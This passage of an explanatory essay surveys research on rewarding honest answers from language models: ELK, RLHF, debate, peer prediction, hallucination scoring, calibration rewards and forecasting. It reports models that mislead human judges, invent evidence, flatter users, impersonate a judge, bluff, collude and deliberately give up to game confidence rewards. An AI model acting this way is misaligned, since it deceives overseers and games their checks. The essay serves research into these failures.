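and "incorrect" matches it with probability 0.26.

A system can earn reward for a dishonest answer if the evaluator makes predictable errors. Suppose an engineer always approves code that passes a familiar set of tests, and the system is 99% sure that some code passes the tests but contains a bug. The system earns the reward by answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every system that earns the maximum training reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer where it believes a different one. They call such a system an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

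The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The proof compares two reward functions, one that rewards matching the truth and one that rewards matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, both functions favour the same answers there. A system that has learned to match the evaluator therefore looks perfect throughout training. If it is later asked about code that fools the engineer, it gives the engineer's wrong answer. A training method that selects only for performance in training may produce this system.

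The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows only that such a method *may* produce a dishonest system and gives no probability. The theorem also does not rule out methods that do have a preference, for example because they inspect a system's internal calculations as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use feedback from interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a model represents. They also simplify the problem in two ways. They assume that the people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which removes the difficulty with atoms and people in rooms, and they ask for a single best guess, which leaves aside how to reward stated confidence.

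According to the paper, the theorem also applies to systems that don't pursue goals in the world, such as the proposed Scientist AI, which separates what people claim from what is true.

### Approval as a proxy for truth

Developers already train language models on feedback from people who make predictable mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This method uses people's approval as a proxy, though the developers may want correct answers.

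*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between how correct a model's answers are and how correct people think they are. The researchers used ordinary RLHF to train small language models on two tasks whose results they could check. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then recruited people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots and one based on ratings of the same kind of task.

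| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The question-answering models learned to select convenient evidence or invent it. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and that passed every test the judges thought of but failed others. No one had asked the models to do this. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest tests, because human judges tend to write just a few simple ones.

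The models were small by current standards and the judges were in a hurry, so the exact figures won't hold for a large model with patient expert raters. The direction of the effect will probably be the same, since slower judges also have predictable blind spots.

Agreement is an especially easy way to win approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. A sycophantic model behaves much like a human simulator when asked about the user's own beliefs, since it answers with what the user already thinks.

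Its best-known public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that such regressions come from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. A company's explanation of its own update is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but this one is consistent with what Wen and colleagues found.

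*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proves that optimisation increases sycophancy only when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose a user believes something false and 30 of a model's 100 draft replies agree with the user. If 6 of the 10 drafts with the highest rewards agree, training towards those 10 raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 60%. If only 2 of them agree, the same training lowers the rate to 20%.

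Studies disagree about whether RLHF increases sycophancy, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. They often count how many answers change after a user objects. That count depends both on how much the objection lowers the model's confidence and on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of two models' answers by 1. A model that was 60% sure drops to 36% and switches, while one that was 95% sure drops to 87% and doesn't. Across 13 versions of models from before and after post-training, post-training changed initial confidence far more than it changed the effect of objections. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be just as easy to influence as one that often does.

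### Looking inside the model

If we can't tell from the answers which reporter the training has produced, the next step is to examine the model's internal activity. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether the program the model is writing contains a flaw.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people, and it did no better than chance. The same probe had scored 99.3%, on a measure where 50% is chance, on a different model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Perhaps the probe had learned to recognise an effect of the deliberate training that is absent from ordinary errors. The result shows that success against planted deception is a poor test of whether a probe will find deception that arises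 through ordinary training, though one failed probe on a small model doesn't show that the information was absent.

A probe is also a kind of reporter, and it needs labelled examples. If people supply the labels, a probe can learn to detect "people would call this flawed" as easily as "this is flawed", and the two agree on every case that people label correctly. The impossibility theorem still applies unless access to the internals makes training favour one over the other.

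### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction avoids labels by scoring each answer on how well it helps to predict someone else's. Suppose several models read the notes on a death at home and say whether heart disease was the cause. There was no autopsy and there never will be. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer Aₜ, first without and then with a look at another model's answer Aₛ. The model that gave Aₛ receives

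log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ).

It gains if its answer made the other one easier to predict, and loses if it made it harder.

For a worked case, let heart disease be the cause of half of these deaths, and let each model be right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest models then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the expert expects honesty, an honest model's average score is

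0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = 0.066.

A model that always answers "yes" without reading the notes averages −0.069, and one that always gives the opposite of what it believes averages −0.205. Honest answers get the highest average score, even though nobody ever learns what killed any of the patients.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They restate a classical theorem: if all participants start from the same probabilities, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly (no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour), and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for participants with different starting beliefs, provided the pool is large and varied.

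In their main experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of the base model, one told to deceive, answer questions from a set of about 37,000. An untuned model with 135 million parameters acted as the expert. They then trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the result. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well than peer prediction with an expert about a fiftieth of its size.

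A weak expert is an advantage. It can't answer the question unaided, so it relies heavily on the answer it is shown, and a misleading answer harms its forecast more than it would a strong expert's. In another test, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so an organisation that chose the stronger expert would have got misleading scores.

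How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation between average score and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Collusion is another weakness. With one expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half of a group of four, though a smaller expert was more resistant.

In the worked case, if all the models reverse their answers and the expert comes to expect it, they still agree 68% of the time and average 0.066. They could score higher by all reporting what a typical doctor would guess from the notes. They would then always agree, and if the doctor would say "yes" half the time, each would average ln 2, or 0.69, about ten times the honest score. This isn't an equilibrium in the theorem because the theorem assumes each participant has only one private answer to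 report or distort. A capable model can represent both what killed the patient and what a doctor would say, so a group of human simulators could outscore a group of direct translators.

Friedl and colleagues have a more general reservation about such schemes. A mechanism can give a system an incentive to be honest when its answers are rewarded, but ELK requires a system that stays honest after training, when no reward follows the answer.

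### Debate

Debate still relies on a judge but gives the judge help. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Each is rewarded for convincing the judge, who is a human or a weaker AI, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would make arguing for the truth the best strategy. A judge who could never have spotted the picture in front of the camera might recognise it once a debater pointed it out.

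Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements on a scientific or technological topic, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. A weighted combination of several judges' votes raised accuracy to 65.3%.

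Weaker AI judges gained less reliably from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may offer one explanation. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it found that without a hidden source text to quote from, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

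Those experiments used debate to inform a judge, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model at Google DeepMind. A solver answered competition-style mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged. One model played both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained another solver with the same judge and no critic.

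| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

The critic's later effect matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable for questions that nobody can check, because developers couldn't know when to stop training.

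The critic was only as honest as it needed to be to win. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also prevented long explanations of subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations.

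In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they asked it for a verdict, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict. A system can have the right answer available and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge.

Mathematics at least has short answers that can be compared with a key. Theorists worry more about obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with an error that even an honest opponent can't find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the prover–estimator protocol, one line of work on this problem, and the wider effort to find rules under which a limited judge provably reaches the right verdict.

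Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate would solve ELK even if all of this worked. Debaters can improve what people understand, but a predictor learns by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers and may find useful patterns with far less effort than anyone would need to explain them. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned could then take much more effort than training it did. With normal resources, the debaters would explain as much as they could, but if a theft relied on something they hadn't explained, the diamond would still appear to be on its pedestal.

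## Scoring the answers

People who can check an answer still have to decide how many points to give it. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" then gets the same score as a mistake, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination, partly because tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. The same reasoning works for any question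 and any beliefs about the answer, because some possible answer always has a chance of being right.

Errors begin before grading, when a language model first learns to predict text. Many facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help the model predict them. Kalai and his co-authors prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, and admitting ignorance lowers it.

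Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models and 4,326 short factual questions. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.)

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 97% of the time and abstained 3% of the time. GPT-5-mini gave a wrong answer in only 25% of such cases, so most people would rather ask it about their medication.

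The 2025 paper also surveys ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a plausible invention may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Adding a separate hallucination test won't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

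### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for mistakes. Choose a confidence level t, and let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). A model with a chance q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

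For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above a confidence of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected points, right-or-wrong grading | Expected points, wrong answers cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.60 |

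Some school examinations have used such penalties for decades, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Choosing t is difficult. A hospital pharmacist asking about the maximum dose of a drug might want t = 0.99, which deducts 99 points for a mistake. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would probably be happy with 0.3. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model lacks the information to distinguish these cases, and no model will be best for both.

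Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it was willing to abstain.

They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if the two answers disagree. In the usual test, this reduced the errors of all four leading models they tried, but it also reduced their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. Under an open rubric with a stated penalty of 1, the method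 raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores as well.

When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

Users also rarely mention a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests are more realistic in this respect, since in normal use a model has to estimate how much harm an error would do.

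### How a deliberately wrong answer can pay

Another approach is to have the model state a confidence c with its answer, such as "Lisbon, 80%". Each reader can then decide whether 80% is high enough. Scoring the event "my answer is correct" with the Brier score seems a natural way to train the model to state its confidence honestly.

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the event, and here the model writes the answer whose correctness it predicts. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If it tries its best and reports 0.3, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it writes gibberish and reports 0, its score is 0, which is the best possible.

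Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. An obvious repair is to add a point for a correct answer, so that the model receives

1 − k(1 − c)² if it is right, and −kc² if it is wrong,

where k sets how much the confidence matters. A model that does its best, with a chance p of success, and honestly reports c = p can expect

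p − k[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − kp(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and k = 2, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, so giving up is better than trying. With k = 2, this is true for every p between 0 and one half. With k = 1, the expected reward simplifies to p², which is 0.09 here, so trying is better than giving up whenever p is above 0.

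Tan and colleagues set out three conditions that make a reward scheme safe from this trick. Here, f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one.

1. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one.
2. Whatever the chance p of being right, the expected reward pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) must be highest when c = p, and only there.
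3. The expected reward for an honest report must rise with p, so that a better chance of being right is always worth having.

The scheme with k = 2 meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Its honest reward falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25, and returns to 0 only at p = 0.5. A scheme that meets the first two conditions fails the third if a right answer earns less than a wrong one when both are given with confidence close to zero. With k = 2, the right answer earns about −1 and the wrong one about 0. The log score also fails, however large the fixed bonus for a correct answer, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Developers can fix this by limiting how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 1 and giving the log term a small enough weight.

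The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, with different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions that require combining facts from several passages, some of which are missing. DeepMath and BigMath contain mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
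| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 95.4 | 32.3 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 31.2 |

The Brier score alone destroyed the model's ability to answer. With k = 2, the results varied by dataset. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as one would expect if it was choosing which questions to give up on. On DeepMath, it gave up altogether. On BigMath, almost nothing changed, although the model's chance of answering many of the hard problems correctly must have been below the break-even point of one half. We can work out from the theory which behaviour earns the most reward, but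 not whether a particular training run will discover it.

By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is acceptable when the user wants only reliable answers. But a doctor investigating a rare disease might want a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right, and this training had taught the model to withhold such suggestions. Tan and colleagues warn that the problem can be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may keep rising while the model stops trying to answer some questions.

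Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee good results either. One safe scheme, a mixture of Brier and log scores, left accuracy on easy DeepMath problems at only 33.1%. For small p, its reward for honest effort is about p²/2, half that of the scheme with k = 1, so perhaps the incentive to attempt difficult problems was too weak to affect training.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

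*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces the scheme with k = 1 and proves that it gives the highest expected reward to a model that chooses the answer most likely to be correct and reports its true chance of being correct. The proof extends to other proper scoring rules as long as the score is bounded and the bonus for correctness is large enough. If the unbounded log score replaced the Brier score, with a bonus of 1, a model with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.311 for an honest attempt, but it could get almost 0 by giving up.

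They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed how sure it was, and stated a confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence, with larger groups counting for more.

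| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. The comparison model was right 63% of the time, its calibration error was 0.37, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These are the results we would see if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

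The results in the last column, for unfamiliar kinds of questions, are less encouraging. The combined reward still gave much better calibration than the alternatives, but its average gap of 21 points is large. A hospital that trained a model this way on questions about heart disease shouldn't assume that the model's "90%" would mean the same for questions about drug interactions.

Alternatively, a separate model could be trained to judge the first model's answers. Its calibration was close to that of the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and slightly worse on the other datasets, at 0.24. This approach also requires training and running two large models. On mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Showing the model examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty before the main training gave the best calibration in mathematics,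 but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

### Training a model to meet a stated target

When a model reports 80% confidence, the reader must still decide whether to trust the answer. With an explicit confidence target, the user states the required accuracy in the prompt, and the model answers or abstains. This approach trains the model with the open rubric used in testing. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier, using the t/(1 − t) penalty with randomly chosen targets, but the trained model made about as many errors whatever target the user gave it.

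*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in GRPO, a popular training method. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply's reward is compared with the group's average. The step at fault divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, before training favours the replies with above-average rewards.

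Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four replies of "I don't know", which earn 0. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer earns −1, so the rewards lie 0.5 below and 0.5 above the average. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer earns −9, so they lie 4.5 below and 4.5 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.5 or 4.5, turns both sets into −1 and +1, so training discourages the wrong answers equally strongly at both targets. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

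Dividing the penalty by 1 − t created another problem. At a target of t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and a few such mistakes can overwhelm everything else the model is learning. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training, which removed the division. Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same positive number doesn't change when the model should answer. By the end of training, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Starting with b = 1 didn't work because the penalties were too weak to teach the model to distinguish one target from another.

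With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. When the user required an answer to every question, the model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for correctness.

Accuracy of 81% is still below a target of 90%, and obscure facts cause much of the shortfall. Even a larger version, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of the ten targets by an average of 37 points on one set of factual questions, though it always met the target on school mathematics. Asking for 90% therefore makes the model more cautious but doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy.

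He and colleagues also compared their method with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. The score rewarded correct answers and penalised mistakes according to the target. Damani and colleagues' method scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and lower with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). It also reported confidences only in steps of ten points, so a user could not set a useful threshold between 80% and 90%. Its advantage is that one answer can serve several readers, so a nurse and a pharmacist can see the same "80%" and reach different decisions.

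### Choosing among proper scoring rules

For a question about a future event, the probability is the answer, so there is no separate answer for the model to make worse. If the forecast also doesn't affect the event, it might seem that developers can use any proper scoring rule.

The rules differ, however, in how heavily they penalize particular errors. Suppose an event happens after a model gave it a 1% chance instead of 2%. The lower forecast worsens the log score by 0.69, about three times as much as saying 40% instead of 50% would. It worsens the Brier score by only 0.02, less than a fifth as much as saying 40% instead of 50% would. With a limited number of training examples, the two rules may therefore produce different forecasters, although perfectly honest forecasts would score best on average under both.

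Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, on subjects such as tariffs, elections and inflation, and used 7,076 for training and 965 for the final test. They gave the model only articles from before a cut-off date, asked it for a probability, and scored its answer against what happened later. They did five training runs that differed only in the scoring rule.

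Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which is also standard, and two rules from the beta family, which lets the designer choose the probabilities at which errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near one half. The last column of the table gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

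| Rule used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Correct ranking (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
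| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, and a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of 0.204. All five rules improved the model, and four of them gave similar results. Beta(8,8) did worst on every measure except ranking. This makes sense because most of the events were unlikely, and that rule scores a forecast of 2% almost the same as one of 8%.

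The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but this may be partly luck. The main comparison used one random seed per rule, and another run with the same rule might have come out differently. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance were not stable. They also used the same settings for every rule, and a rule that did badly might do better with settings tuned for it.

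One difference did persist in the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information about which events would happen, and less random noise. The log-trained model had less noise, and the Brier-trained model had more information. Someone who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging removes much of the noise. Someone who must act on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained model.

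Like He and colleagues, they left out the division by the standard deviation, and a small example shows what it can do to a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.7 is better by 0.32. On average the honest forecast wins, since 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096 is more than 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056. After the division, the better forecast gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the margin. The exaggerated forecast is better 70% of the time, so training now favours it. (Larger groups weaken this effect, because the margins then matter to some extent.)

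### Contests that pay only the winner

Human forecasters face the same temptation when only their rank matters. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters competing for one prize. One believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival believes 0.9. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. Exaggerating would lower her expected pay if the Brier score determined it, but here the score determines only who comes first.

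Contestants do behave like this. The data science website Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

An organisation that tests many bots and keeps the one with the best score is running a similar contest, even if no bot is trying to win. Over five tosses of a fair coin, an honest bot gives heads a 50% chance each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the organisation also tests 32 bots that are always certain, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails, one of them will get a perfect score of 0 and the organisation will choose it. A longer test makes this much less likely. Over 50 tosses, a bot that guesses with complete certainty beats the honest one only if it gets at least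 38 right, which happens about once in 6,500 attempts.

Forecasting websites have created other odd incentives. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments, as they then worked, gave people a reason to distort their probabilities to reach the few places that paid money, and to keep useful information to themselves. On sites that rank people by their average Brier score, a forecaster can do better by avoiding uncertain questions, which are often the ones clients most want help with. Someone whose average is 0.09 should skip a question with a 30% chance of "yes", even if she knows that 30% is right, because her expected score on it is 0.21, which is worse.

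Paying every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but organisers often prefer one large prize, which attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

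With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning can be set to one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, suppose the rival reports 0.9. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.8, her chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, which averages 50.5% by her own beliefs. If she reports 0.95, her average falls to 49.4%, so honesty now gives her a better chance of winning, by about one percentage point.

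The drawback is that luck decides most of the result. If the true probability is 0.8, she is the better forecaster but wins only slightly more than half the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, with two forecasters and one event, no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate person more often, under mild conditions. With many events, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This version guarantees honesty only if learning the result of one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another, so the guarantee doesn't hold for questions about different states in the same election.

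## When the answer changes the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, and many forecasts do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change what it predicts. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

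Some of these predictions make themselves false. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a widely noticed forecast from the summer of 2014, which projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The number proved far too high, perhaps partly because the forecast alarmed people into responding. If it did, a forecaster paid for accuracy would have lost money for giving a useful warning.

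Other predictions fulfil themselves. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a timetable for the whole industry, because every manufacturer expected to fall behind if it missed the next date. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Moore's law helped companies to coordinate, but a prediction that a bank will fail can cause it to fail.

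### The bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces r, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

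A fixed point is a prediction that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome, so f(r) = r. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, because each makes one of the brackets zero. The table lists these and some other announcements, with the expected Brier score of each.

| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
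| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
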